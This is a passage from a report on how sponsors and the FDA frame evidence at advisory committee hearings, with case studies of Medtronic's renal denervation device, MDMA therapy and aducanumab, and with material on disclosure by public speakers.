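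Another analysis in the FDA's summary makes the failed trial look something like a success. It compares each of the 206 treated patients with each of the 131 sham patients, for 26,986 pairs. A patient wins a pair if their 24-hour blood pressure fell by at least 5 mmHg more than the other patient's. If the difference was less than that, the patient with the smaller increase in medication wins. Treated patients won 47.8% of the pairs and lost 32.0%, a statistically significant "win ratio" of about 1.5. The result was probably favourable partly because this method counted the good pilot results in full. The planned analysis gave them little weight because they disagreed with the later phase. The FDA asked the panel whether the "winners" were really better off.

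Medtronic's choice of comparator and endpoint mattered more at the hearing. On its summary slide, the company described a "clinically meaningful and sustained" reduction compared with baseline. On another slide, it said reductions had been "equal to or greater than" those in the sham group on all endpoints, though one of the differences was only 0.03 mmHg. It also stressed readings taken in a doctor's office, which favoured the device by 4 to 5 mmHg even in the failed trial. It then told the panel that every 5 mmHg reduction in office pressure translates into 10% fewer major cardiovascular events. That figure came from drug trials with about 345,000 participants, and the slide gave no starting risk, so members could not work out how many patients would avoid an event.

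Three outside physicians, from Pennsylvania, Georgia and Germany, gave most of Medtronic's presentation. The company listed its own statisticians only as "additional experts". At least two of the three physicians had published research from Medtronic's studies, so they knew the evidence well and had a professional stake in it. The FDA's first speaker was a biomedical engineer, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval Application (PMA) for Medtronic, Inc.'s Symplicity Spyral Radiofrequency Renal Denervation* (2023). The two sides' speakers differed considerably in status, whatever the quality of their arguments.

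The FDA's emphasis is also open to question. It asked the panel about a difference between countries in the failed trial. Outside the United States the device did better than the sham by 4.8 mmHg, while among American patients the sham did better by 1.5 mmHg. The p-value for this contrast was 0.011, but the FDA's chart of subgroups gives about two dozen such p-values, and chance would produce roughly one below 0.05. The summary also puts the rate of serious safety events at 0.04%. The correct figure seems to be 0.4%, since Medtronic reported one event among 253 patients.

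The panel agreed with the FDA on most of these points, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023). Members considered 24-hour readings the gold standard, and none thought office readings alone were enough. They judged the effect in the successful trial to be smaller than that of a single drug, and doubted that drug changes alone explained the failed trial's result. Most were either unsure whether the benefit lasted or thought it did not.

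Even so, they voted 7–6 that the device was effective, after voting unanimously that it was safe. They split 6–6, with one abstention, on whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and the chair broke the tie by voting no. In its statement that day, Medtronic (2023) accurately called this vote "closely divided". The FDA approved the device anyway, as Medtronic (2023) announced on November 17.

Members' stated reasons suggest that they noticed the main framing choices and discounted them. The framing could still have affected the outcome, because changing one member's vote is enough to reverse a 7–6 result.

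### A drug: MDMA-assisted therapy

On June 4, 2024, a drug committee considered MDMA, also known as ecstasy, as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The sponsor, Lykos Therapeutics, wanted it approved for use alongside psychotherapy. In the company's two main trials, every patient had psychotherapy with either MDMA or a placebo.

The two briefing documents name the treatment differently on their title pages. Lykos Therapeutics' *Sponsor Briefing Document* (2024) describes an MDMA capsule "with psychological intervention" and abbreviates the combination to MDMA-AT. The FDA (2024) gives only the name of the drug, midomafetamine. The difference mattered because Lykos considered the combination its product, while the FDA, which regulates the capsule but has no authority over psychotherapy, wanted to know how much the capsule contributed.

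They disagreed much less about the numbers. On a scale of PTSD symptoms, patients on MDMA improved 9 points more than the placebo group in one trial and 12 points more in the other. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposed the application, pointed out that the FDA and the sponsor had set 10 points as the low end of a meaningful improvement. By that standard, one trial fell short and the other narrowly passed. But this comparison was also a form of framing. If the 10 points referred to how much an individual patient improves, as the wording suggests, then 10 points is a harsh standard for the average difference between two groups that both had therapy.

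The main dispute was about blinding. MDMA has such strong effects that most patients could tell whether they had taken it, a problem called functional unblinding. Patients who know they received a much-discussed new treatment may expect to improve and then report that they did. Those who know they got the placebo may be disappointed. Lykos used independent raters who did not know which treatment a patient had received. This guards against bias from the raters, but they relied on what patients told them, so patients' expectations could still bias the ratings. Public Citizen argued that nobody could discount or measure this bias.

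The FDA's *Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC) Meeting* (2024) listed functional unblinding first among its points for discussion on effectiveness, followed by how long the benefit lasts and what the therapy contributes. It also raised gaps in the safety data. The agency did not dispute the need for new treatments. Farchione (2024), in *Midomafetamine Capsules (NDA 215455)*, the opening slides from the head of the FDA's psychiatry division, noted that only two drugs were approved for PTSD and that fewer than 20–30% of patients achieve full remission on them.

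The FDA's advisory committee voted 9–2 that the data did not show MDMA to be effective for PTSD and 10–1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. Kekatos and Nissen (2024) reported in *FDA advisers vote against recommending approval of MDMA as treatment for PTSD* that members appeared to have serious doubts about both safety and efficacy. Several still thought the approach was promising, according to Healio's *It just needs to be better studied* (2024). The FDA rejected the application in August 2024.

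A committee member using the list of eight signs would have caught many of the problems in Medtronic's slides but missed the central problem with MDMA. Lykos's trials had a primary endpoint, a placebo group and two statistically significant results, but the placebo comparison was weak because patients could tell they had been given a placebo. The votes also didn't follow the trials' main results. Medtronic won its vote on effectiveness with one successful trial and one failed one, while Lykos lost heavily with two successful trials.

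### What researchers have measured

Two cases can show how framing works, but not how often sponsors do it or whether it helps them win votes. The largest count, in Smith's master's thesis, covers 7,422 slides from 38 drug meetings in 2010. About 30% of the slides contained data. Of these, 51% of the FDA's slides and 41% of the sponsors' used only tables, while sponsors used more graphs. Both sides mostly drew the same kinds of graph. The biggest difference was in bar graphs, which made up 36% of the sponsors' graphs and 28% of the FDA's.

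Smith offers two explanations for the gap. The FDA may prefer exact values to general impressions, or sponsors may draw more graphs because they can hire slide designers, a job Smith once held. The thesis leaves out backup slides and does not examine labels or colour, so it shows how often sponsors used graphs but not whether the graphs were misleading. Smith says it also cannot show any effect on members' decisions.

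Some experiments have tested how the format of data affects decisions, though not at hearings. In two that Smith describes, people saw data on the benefits and risks of two drugs and chose one for themselves or for their child in a fictional case. Format affected what they understood. But Smith also quotes Feldman-Stewart and colleagues, who noted that graphs had done better than tables in some studies, equally well in others and worse in the rest. A committee of specialists who also hear from the FDA might well react differently from a parent with one page of figures.

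The evidence is better on what sponsors leave out when nobody is there to contradict them. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. Lurie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, examined the letters for all 61 applications that first received one between August 2008 and June 2013. They split the letters into 687 statements and looked for each one in the company's press release.

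The press releases matched 93 of the statements, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and 13 press releases matched none of the statements in the corresponding letter. Companies were more forthcoming about requests for a new clinical trial, which they mentioned in 19 of 32 cases, perhaps because investors would soon have found out. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

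Lurie also told The Rheumatologist that only a minority of the press releases clearly stated that the company could not yet sell its product. Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company published the letter itself.

The lawyers Karst and Torrente (2015) observed in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that several FDA employees co-wrote the study, and they saw it as part of a campaign by the agency to release the letters. The agency's interest does not make the counts wrong, but outsiders could not check them while the letters were secret. According to RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*, Lurie saw three ways to inform the public: companies could publish the letters, companies could write fuller press releases, or the FDA could publish the letters itself, probably after changing its regulations. *Reviving the FDA's Authority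 to Publicly Explain Why New Drug Applications Are Approved or Rejected*, a law article, called it "puzzling" that the FDA's plans for greater openness left the letters out.

The FDA eventually took the third route. In July 2025 it published more than 200 letters about products it had since approved. In September it added a batch about products it had not approved, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. Anyone can now repeat the comparison. It would be useful to know whether companies have become more candid now that readers can check their claims.

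These numbers do not apply directly to hearings. A press release is aimed mainly at investors, and the FDA does not reply to it. At a hearing, the sponsor knows that members have the FDA's briefing document and that the agency's reviewers speak next. If companies leave out 86% of the criticism when they speak alone, there is good reason to have someone else speak after them.

Transcripts could in principle connect what presenters say to how members vote. S. Scott Graham and colleagues tried a version of this in *Statistical Genre Analysis* (2015), a pilot study that looked for the standard form of sponsors' presentations to drug committees and for departures from it that might work better. They described their findings as preliminary. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used transcripts with a mathematical model of how members learn from one another before they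 vote, and estimated that deliberation makes the committee's decisions significantly more accurate. This is encouraging, since discussion lets members correct a colleague who has accepted a slide uncritically. But the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what members know, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the sponsor's framing.

### Why nobody has isolated the effect on votes

Scoring each sponsor's presentation for the signs in the table and comparing the scores with the votes would probably give the wrong answer, because the quality of the product affects both. A company with an excellent drug can present just its primary endpoint, while one whose trial failed needs subgroups, secondary endpoints and comparisons with baseline. Heavy framing would therefore go together with negative votes, and a researcher might mistakenly conclude that framing backfires. No one has a measure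 of product quality that is independent of the trial results the sponsor is presenting.

Statistical adjustment would help only a little. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest*, used data on the disease, the sponsor, the main trials and the voting members to look for predictors of recommendations by the FDA's committee on stomach and bowel drugs. A researcher could add a score for framing to these variables, but two trials with similar recorded data can still differ in ways that experts notice, as the MDMA hearing showed.

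There is also no comparison group, because every sponsor frames its results. The closest substitute would be to compare votes at meetings where FDA staff gave a talk about the product with votes at meetings where they did not. Public Citizen's *Petition to Include an FDA Staff Presentation at Certain Advisory Committee Meetings* counted 49 drug meetings since 1997 without such a talk. But the FDA decided when its staff would present. If they skipped the talk mainly when the agency's reviewers had no objections, members would have voted yes more often at those meetings even if they had heard from FDA staff.

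### An experiment that could

An experiment can control for quality by giving people the same trial results in different frames. Researchers would take perhaps six past applications that few people remember, disguise the products and prepare two versions of each sponsor's case. One version would keep the sponsor's framing, and the other would follow a fixed format, with the primary endpoint first, the control group's figure beside every treated group's, benefits and harms as counts per 10,000 patients, and the number of missing patients stated plainly. Independent statisticians would confirm that every sentence in both versions is true.

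The researchers would then assign former committee members, and other specialists who could serve, to one version at random. They would also assign half of each group to receive the FDA's critique. This gives four groups:

| | Without FDA critique | With FDA critique |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's framing | A | B |
| Fixed format | C | D |

The difference between the votes of A and C shows how framing affects people who hear only the sponsor. The difference between the votes of B and D shows how much of that effect remains after the FDA replies, which matters more for real hearings. If B and D vote alike, organisers can worry less about the sponsor's slides and concentrate on the quality of the FDA's reply.

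All participants would have to answer the same voting question. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of questions with the same regulatory purpose varied substantially between real meetings, and suspected that this influenced votes. Participants should also rate their confidence from 0 to 100, because framing might make them less sure of a no vote without changing it. Members of the cancer-drug committee sometimes say they struggled with a yes-or-no choice, and *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examines how often they did so between 2008 and 2022, and why. A short test of understanding, for example on how many patients in 10,000 benefit, would help show whether framing works by confusing people or by directing their attention.

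The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough participants. A study in which each person votes once needs almost 400 people per version, or nearly 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in yes votes from 50% to 60%. 3D Communications' 2024 survey of members drew only about 400 responses. With that many participants, researchers could reliably detect only shifts of about 14 points or more. Asking each person to judge several applications would help detect smaller shifts, and so would the confidence ratings.

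People who read documents at home also miss the discussion. A second stage could use mock panels of ten, but panel members influence one another, so each panel would provide much less information than ten independent people. Forty panels would need 400 specialists for a day. The FDA could instead randomly assign real meetings to use the fixed format, but it now holds so few meetings that getting an answer would take many years.

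Consultants are in the best position to run an inexpensive test of whether framing affects votes, since they could show different slides to two of their mock panels. If any have done so, they have little reason to publish the results.

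## Wording the questions and dividing the meeting time: the aducanumab hearing

The FDA decides whether committee members vote, words the question, sets the timetable and picks which of its own reviewers speak. These choices can bias a hearing as much as the slides a sponsor prepares. In November 2020 they biased one towards Biogen, which wanted approval for aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved the drug despite the committee's objections.

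### Whether to vote

The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends how committees should vote but not when. It notes only that they typically do not vote on some subjects, such as clinical trial design. Officials therefore decide case by case whether to hold a vote, and a former commissioner, Robert Califf, wanted them to rely on votes less.

Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, said in 2023 that the outcome of votes should be emphasized less, according to *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (Lurie, 2024). He also suggested in interviews that votes can be useful but are not necessary at every meeting, the Federation of American Scientists reported in *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

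The best argument for this position is that a vote count reveals little about members' reasons. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's reviews of cancer drugs, made this argument in 2015 after a meeting on a lung-cancer drug at which nobody voted. He said the agency was more interested in members' "underlying reasons" (Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie, *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees*, 2017).

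Lurie, who led the study of the FDA's rejection letters and now heads a consumer advocacy group, replied that members already explain their votes, so the agency can have both votes and explanations. He suspected that the real reason for dropping votes was to avoid controversy when the FDA goes against one. Several senior FDA officials had also argued for keeping votes.

Most committee members agree with Lurie. Of 30 current and former members whom the Federation of American Scientists interviewed in 2024, 87% gave voting the highest score for importance. In 3D Communications' survey of more than 400, 95% wanted to keep voting for reviews of benefits and risks. These figures are weak evidence for keeping votes, because people who vote have an obvious reason to value voting.

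Lurie's stronger argument, about accountability, is that a vote makes the committee face the same decision as the agency, whether to approve. This is true only when the committee votes on approval, and committees often vote on other questions.

### What to ask

Gulfo and colleagues examined the voting questions at 144 meetings on drugs and biological medicines between January 2011 and August 2016. They sorted the meetings by how directly the FDA had asked about approval:

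| Type of question | Example | Share of meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Should Arymo ER be approved for the proposed indication?" | 20% |
| Indirect | Does the overall profile of sugammadex "support the approval of this application"? | 46% |
| Nothing about approval | Have trials of teduglutide shown "a clinically meaningful benefit"? | 34% |

Whether the FDA asked directly depended heavily on which division ran the meeting. The division for heart and kidney drugs asked directly every time, the cancer division did at one of its 25 meetings, and the division for nervous-system drugs, which later handled aducanumab, never did.

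The FDA made the indirect approach its general policy for devices. Until May 2010, panels chose among "approval", "approvable with conditions" and "not approvable". The agency then replaced that choice with the present three votes. It said that panels' discussions had not always matched their final votes, and that members could now stick to their scientific expertise and leave regulatory issues alone. Gulfo and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the law, which asks device panels for a recommendation on approval. Separate votes have an advantage, as the split over the Galleri cancer test showed, but officials have to infer what the panel would recommend.

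That inference can go wrong. At a 1998 meeting on the antibiotic Synercid, members answered both kinds of question for each of four uses. For one type of resistant bacteria, they voted 7–3 that the sponsor had not shown the drug to be safe and effective, then 9–1 to recommend approving it. Presumably they thought that patients with few alternatives should have it despite the weak evidence. For the other three uses, the two votes matched. An organiser with room for two questions could copy this design, which separates what members think of the evidence from what they would do about it.

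A similar gap may have appeared in 2016 over eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The sponsor had followed 12 boys on the drug for four years and compared them with similar patients in Italy and Belgium. The FDA asked whether this provided "substantial evidence" of effectiveness and attached a long definition of the term. Members voted 7–3 that it did not. Bruce Ovbiagele, a neurologist who voted no, said that "the drug definitely works, but the question was framed differently". The FDA approved eteplirsen five months later, to much criticism. Gulfo and colleagues have "little doubt" that a direct question would have produced a favourable vote, but they base this on a few remarks like Ovbiagele's.

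The phrase "substantial evidence" can confuse committee members even without a long definition. Later in 2016, a committee voted 10–5, with one abstention, that there was substantial evidence for bezlotoxumab, which prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The chair voted no because he saw a "preponderance of evidence" but thought "substantial" required more. According to Gulfo and colleagues, he had misunderstood a legal term that describes the kind of studies a sponsor must run, not how impressive the results must be. If an experienced chair can misunderstand the phrase, an organiser should explain it before the vote or avoid it.

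The FDA recommends that a voting question have few qualifiers, contain no double negatives and "not be leading". It also wants officials to answer questions about what the voting question means before voting starts, and to include voting questions in the briefing materials where possible. But in one vote on the cancer drug pixantrone, the FDA asked: "Is this single incomplete trial adequate to support approval?" Members voted 9–0 that it was not. The trial may well have deserved that result, but the wording made the FDA's own view clear.

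### Voting order and speaking time

Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and shows that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the FDA switched to simultaneous voting. Most of the decline was associated with broader discussion before the vote, perhaps because members who cannot see a colleague's vote have more reason to ask what that colleague thinks.

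Speaking time has been studied less, but many people have complained about it. Joseph Gulfo's complaint comes from his own hearing in 2010, when he presented a device for detecting melanoma to an FDA panel. He says the agency's speakers then made 13 medically false statements about the disease. He had ten minutes at the end to respond, and the chair gave him five more. He and his colleagues want sponsors to have a full hour for rebuttal before a vote, to see the discussion questions in advance, and to have some way of challenging the choice of panel members.

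They draw a comparison with a criminal trial in which the FDA is both prosecutor and judge. The comparison fairly describes the agency's power, but it depends on the FDA opposing the sponsor, and at the aducanumab hearing the agency's neurologists were on the sponsor's side. Members complained there that Biogen and the FDA had "talked down the clock" and had not adequately answered their questions, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. An extra hour for the sponsor would have made this worse. It seems more sensible to set aside time for members' questions first and fit both presentations into what remains.

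### Two trials that disagreed

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain that are a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302, each with about 1,650 people in the early stages of the disease. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The primary endpoint was their decline on an 18-point dementia scale after 78 weeks. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis indicated that neither was likely to succeed.

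Doctors had kept collecting data between the cutoff for that analysis and the announcement. With these data included, the two trials' results differed. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than patients on placebo, a statistically significant slowing of about 23%. In Study 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than patients on placebo. Biogen also had favourable results from Study 103, a much smaller early trial that it had designed mainly to test safety.

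Biogen attributed the conflict to dosing. About two-thirds of the patients carried APOE4, a gene variant that makes the drug's main side effect more likely. Biogen limited these patients' dose at first, then raised the limit partway through. Study 301 was further along by then, so fewer of its patients received a full course at the highest dose. In an analysis that Biogen devised after seeing the results, the Study 301 patients who had received the most aducanumab did about as well as similar patients in Study 302.

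This was a reasonable hypothesis, and the usual way to test it would have been another trial. Instead, in June 2019, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the existing data together. Congressional staff later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two over the following year, and found no official record of what was said in 66 of them (House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, 2022; Aduhelm was the drug's brand name).

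The FDA's statisticians took part in the joint work at first. In September 2019 one of them, Tristan Massie, told an internal meeting that the drug did not have substantial evidence of effectiveness. The neurologists reviewing the application did not attend. From about October the joint work continued largely without the statisticians, who said the neurologists had told them they were no longer needed. They also said that in July 2020 Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, told them to concentrate on Study 302 and said they did not have to review Study 301. These accounts come from an internal FDA review, parts of which appear in the same committees' *Aduhelm Investigation Food and Drug Administration Selected Investigation Documents* (2022).

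### One document for two authors

Dunn's office and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the committee. Only the FDA's cancer office had used this format before, and it had done so nine times. According to Public Citizen's *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen's BLA for Aducanumab* (2020), the document was 139 pages long and most of the text appeared to be Biogen's. The FDA's comments were in boxes, each between one sentence and a page long, and in most of them the FDA agreed with the company.

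Under the usual timetable, a sponsor finishes its document before it sees the FDA's, but Biogen saw the agency's responses in draft. On October 9, 2020, FDA staff also asked Biogen to move a paragraph from the agency's response into the company's section, and the final version includes the change. A committee member who read that paragraph would have thought Biogen wrote it.

The statisticians learned of the joint document when a draft arrived two or three days before their comments were due. Massie wrote an independent review, which went into the briefing package. Including it was probably the most important decision anyone made about the hearing. Dunn recalled that the leaders of the statistics division had insisted on it, although the division's director did not remember the conversation.

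Massie's review gave members several reasons to doubt the favourable trial:

- After Biogen raised the dose limit in Study 302, the high-dose group declined at about the same rate as before. The placebo group's average decline grew from 1.51 to 1.75 points, so an unlucky placebo group could have created the apparent benefit.
- Patients without APOE4 generally received more full doses, because the original limit did not apply to them. If dosing explained the results, they should have benefited most, but they did no better than patients on placebo.
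- About a third of the high-dose group had abnormalities on brain scans, a known side effect that led doctors to pause treatment and order more scans. Those patients could guess that they were on the drug, and the dementia score depends partly on what patients and carers report. (The MDMA trials had the same problem in a more extreme form.)
- Almost half the patients had no 78-week measurement because Biogen had stopped the trial early.

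Biogen responded to some of these objections. One of its statisticians told the committee that the change in the placebo group had a minimal effect, and that the result held when the company excluded data collected after the scan abnormalities appeared. Massie thought this exclusion did not solve the problem, because the treatment groups were no longer comparable. Members were not persuaded, and the committee ran out of time to discuss the placebo group further.

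### The questions and the votes

The committee met online on November 6, 2020. Biogen presented its case, and the FDA's neurologists then presented a similar one. Massie was not on the programme, though the FDA posted a recording of his slides on its website. The question wording below comes from the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), and the vote counts come from *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020).

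| Voting question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301", give "strong evidence that supports the effectiveness of aducanumab"? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103 "provide supportive evidence of the effectiveness of aducanumab"? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented "strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect on Alzheimer's disease pathophysiology", meaning a measurable effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
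| "In light of the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses" of both large trials, the results of Study 103 and the effect on the disease's biology, "is it reasonable to consider Study 302 as primary evidence of effectiveness"? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Members were told to answer the first question without considering half of the main evidence. The last question opens with 33 words of preamble. Its wording also presupposes that the exploratory analyses had provided "understanding", which members doubted.

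In the FDA's defence, a single large trial can legally be enough if it is strong, so the agency could legitimately ask how strong Study 302 was. It did eventually ask members whether judging Study 302 alone was reasonable, but only after asking them to judge it that way. The reverse order would have been fairer, and also more informative, because a no to the question about Study 302's strength could mean either that the trial was weak or that the member refused to set Study 301 aside.

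Members objected to the wording during the meeting. Even the industry representative, Michael Gold of the drug company AbbVie, took "particular issue" with separating two trials of identical design. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, called the case "terrifically one-sided" and criticised the FDA for giving the same conclusions as the sponsor while its own statistician, Massie, had no presentation. At least three members thanked Massie by name in their closing remarks.

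The "uncertain" button was new, and members used it for 13 of their 44 votes. It let them answer the third question honestly, where a forced choice would have hidden how unsure they were. But six of the 11 members chose "uncertain" on that question, so the FDA got little guidance on the subject that turned out to matter most.

None of the four questions mentioned approval. Alzforum reported that members "unanimously voted against approval", and the congressional staff wrote that none of them had voted to recommend it. The second statement is literally true, but the members were never asked to vote on approval.

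### Approval on other grounds

The committee's scepticism had support inside the FDA. In April 2021 a council of senior officials discussed the application, and most of them thought the evidence fell short of the standard for ordinary approval. One official suggested accelerated approval instead, which lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory measurement, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. According to the minutes, the council did not pursue the idea because nobody had presented it as an option.

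Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it was considering that route, and on June 7, 2021, it approved aducanumab because the drug reduces amyloid plaques, without going back to the committee. Five of the 11 members had voted yes on whether the drug affects the biology of the disease, but the committee had never voted on whether clearing plaques was likely to help patients, the judgement on which the approval depended.

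The FDA accepted that Biogen had not met the ordinary standard and applied a different one, so strictly it did not contradict a vote. Committee members still felt overruled. Three resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

Later trials suggest that the question deserved its own hearing. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Two months later, a third such antibody, gantenerumab, failed in two trials. Clearing plaques was a worthwhile goal but did not guarantee that patients would benefit. A committee could have helped the FDA decide how much weight to give plaque removal.

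### The investigations and the drug's withdrawal

Public Citizen complained about the collaboration a month after the hearing, and the FDA's office of medical policy looked into it. In a report finished a week before the approval, the office found that the contacts with Biogen had "exceeded the norm in some respects" but suited the agency's mission, given how badly patients needed a treatment and how puzzling the data were. It was more critical of how the FDA had handled the disagreement among its staff. It found that staff had not taken the dispute to senior managers early enough, and that the joint document did not appear to give the neurologists' and statisticians' views equal weight. The office concluded that the joint format had been inappropriate in this case.

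After an 18-month investigation that drew on more than 500,000 pages of records, the congressional staff were more critical than the FDA's internal reviewers. The reviewers had justified the close collaboration partly by citing Dunn's view that Study 302 might be "a home run". The staff pointed out that the FDA had agreed to work with Biogen before anyone had done the analyses needed to support that view. They recommended that the agency record all its substantive contacts with sponsors and set rules for joint briefing documents. The FDA told them in August 2022 that it was still working on similar recommendations from its own review.

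By then the drug had failed commercially. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year and soon cut that to $28,200. Several large hospitals refused to offer it, and sales in 2021 came to only $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most Alzheimer's patients, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. The next month Biogen said it was eliminating most of its commercial support for the drug.

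The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete another trial to test whether aducanumab helps patients. In January 2024 the company announced that it was abandoning the drug and ending that trial. It said safety and effectiveness had nothing to do with the decision. As a result, nobody is likely to find out whether Study 302 or Study 301 was closer to the truth.

### Why the framing failed

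At most hearings, the FDA's reviewers challenge the sponsor's case. At the aducanumab hearing, the FDA and the sponsor gave the committee the same favourable interpretation, in a shared document and through loaded questions. The committee still rejected it almost unanimously, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that experts simply accept what they are told.

Massie's review is the most likely reason. Members had read it before the meeting and, according to Alzforum, referred to it repeatedly. It gave them specific analyses to ask about, which they could not have produced from the joint document in the time they had. The committee's membership also helped, because Emerson could judge a statistical argument for himself, and Kesselheim and Caleb Alexander of Johns Hopkins specialized in how regulators evaluate drugs.

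The committee members might have voted no even without the dissenting statistician's review. A failed trial of identical design is hard to hide, and three outside neurologists had published a critique a few days earlier. When Alzforum asked 21 Alzheimer's researchers, 18 wanted more data before approval. If the problem had been subtler than two contradictory trials, members would probably have depended much more on the statistician.

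The easiest protection for an organiser is therefore to send members any serious internal dissent in writing, under the dissenter's name. Letting the dissenter speak is better still, since Massie could then have answered Biogen's objections properly. Fifteen minutes would have been enough for his main points and would have been little trouble for the FDA.

Members of the aducanumab committee learned that the FDA had used a different standard from the one they discussed only when the agency announced its decision. No arrangement of the hearing could have prevented this. An agency that receives unwelcome advice can look for a question it has not asked the committee and answer that one itself. Officials may have good reasons to change the legal basis for a decision, and a second full meeting takes months to organise. But they could still send members the new question in writing, or at least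 explain publicly why they had not.

### The case for joint documents, and against

The FDA's cancer office began testing joint briefing documents in 2019 to avoid describing the same trials twice and shorten the reading. It consulted its advisory committee first and reported positive feedback. Pazdur wanted to make the format standard for cancer drugs, according to the Pink Sheet's *Point-Counterpoint*.

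A joint document has real merit because it can put each of the sponsor's claims beside the agency's answer. A member who has time for only one document will see both positions, and nobody has to compare two sets of tables to find where they differ.

Alexander, who sat on the aducanumab committee, considers joint documents risky. Lurie wants the FDA to ban them, because one reason to hold a meeting is that the agency and the sponsor may interpret the data differently. He counted three more joint documents on cancer drugs between March 2023 and April 2024, after the congressional report. Peter Stein, who directed the agency's Office of New Drugs, said most of the FDA's other drug offices were likely to keep using separate documents.

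Much of what went wrong with aducanumab came from how the two sides wrote their joint document. Biogen could revise its text after seeing the FDA's answers, the FDA edited Biogen's sections, and one office spoke for a divided agency. A joint document could avoid these problems if the sponsor submitted its final text first, the FDA then added its replies, and each section carried its authors' names. Separate documents with a short joint summary of the disputed points would provide most of the convenience of a joint document with less risk.

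The FDA's internal reviewers proposed a simpler rule, that the agency should use a joint document "only when there is a unified FDA perspective on the data". The cancer office's staff had also said that the format would not suit cases where reviewers disagreed. But the agency may not learn of a disagreement in time. Dunn's office said it had not grasped how deep the disagreement was until about ten days before the aducanumab package was due, more than a year after Massie first said that the evidence was inadequate. For the rule to work, someone has to ask the statisticians for their conclusion before anyone starts writing the document.

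## Public speakers and patient representatives with ties to the sponsor

The FDA reserves the open public hearing for people other than the sponsor. But a sponsor can pay for patients to travel to the meeting and speak in favour of its product, and it can give money to a patient group whose director sits on the committee. Committee members then hear parts of the sponsor's case from people who seem independent.

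Public speakers only testify, usually for five to ten minutes each. Patient and consumer representatives are members of the committee, so they receive the briefing documents and can question both sides. They usually vote on drugs but not on devices.

### What each must disclose

| | Disclosure to the FDA | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Public speaker | Voluntary | Whatever the speaker chooses to say |
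| Guest speaker whom the FDA invites | Required | Any conflict that the FDA has decided to allow |
| Patient or consumer representative | Required | Waivers for financial conflicts, but not permissions for looser ties |

In its guidance on public hearings, the FDA (2013) asks the chair to read out a statement encouraging speakers to mention any relevant payments, including travel costs, but allowing them to comment even if they prefer not to discuss their finances. Committee members may question a speaker about the testimony but should not ask further about money. Public Citizen wanted members to be free to ask, and the FDA refused, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *FDA Policy On Financial Conflicts Of Public Speakers At Advisory Panels Unchanged*.

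Most public speakers say whether they have ties to the sponsor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) counted 137 presentations by public speakers, of which 109 included a disclosure statement, usually that the speaker had no ties. The other 28 included no statement either way. One speaker said that the drug company had requested the testimony and paid for the trip. Speakers seem more likely to disclose when the chair makes an announcement about disclosure. Public Citizen reported a disclosure rate of 72% when the chair did so and 58% when the chair did not.

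The rules for patient representatives are stricter. The FDA pays for their time and travel, so they don't need a sponsor's help to attend, and they must report their interests before each meeting. But a representative on the board of a charity that the sponsor supports may have no financial conflict in the legal sense. The FDA calls this an "appearance issue", meaning a tie that could make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality. It can authorize the member to take part anyway. The FDA does not publish these authorizations, and officials told GAO that government ethics regulations generally forbid publishing them.

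### Who speaks at the public hearing

The best evidence comes from a study of 161 meetings on drug approvals between 2015 and 2023. Leah Rand and colleagues reviewed 1,481 testimonies by 1,217 people, according to *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*, from their institution, Mass General Brigham. Patients and their relatives gave 48% of the testimonies, and clinicians gave 21%.

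Overall, 82% of speakers supported approval, as did 99% of patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, often through a clinical trial. The only group that mostly opposed approval was public health advocates from organisations not devoted to a single disease, such as Public Citizen. They gave 13% of the testimonies, and 72% of those did not support the drug.

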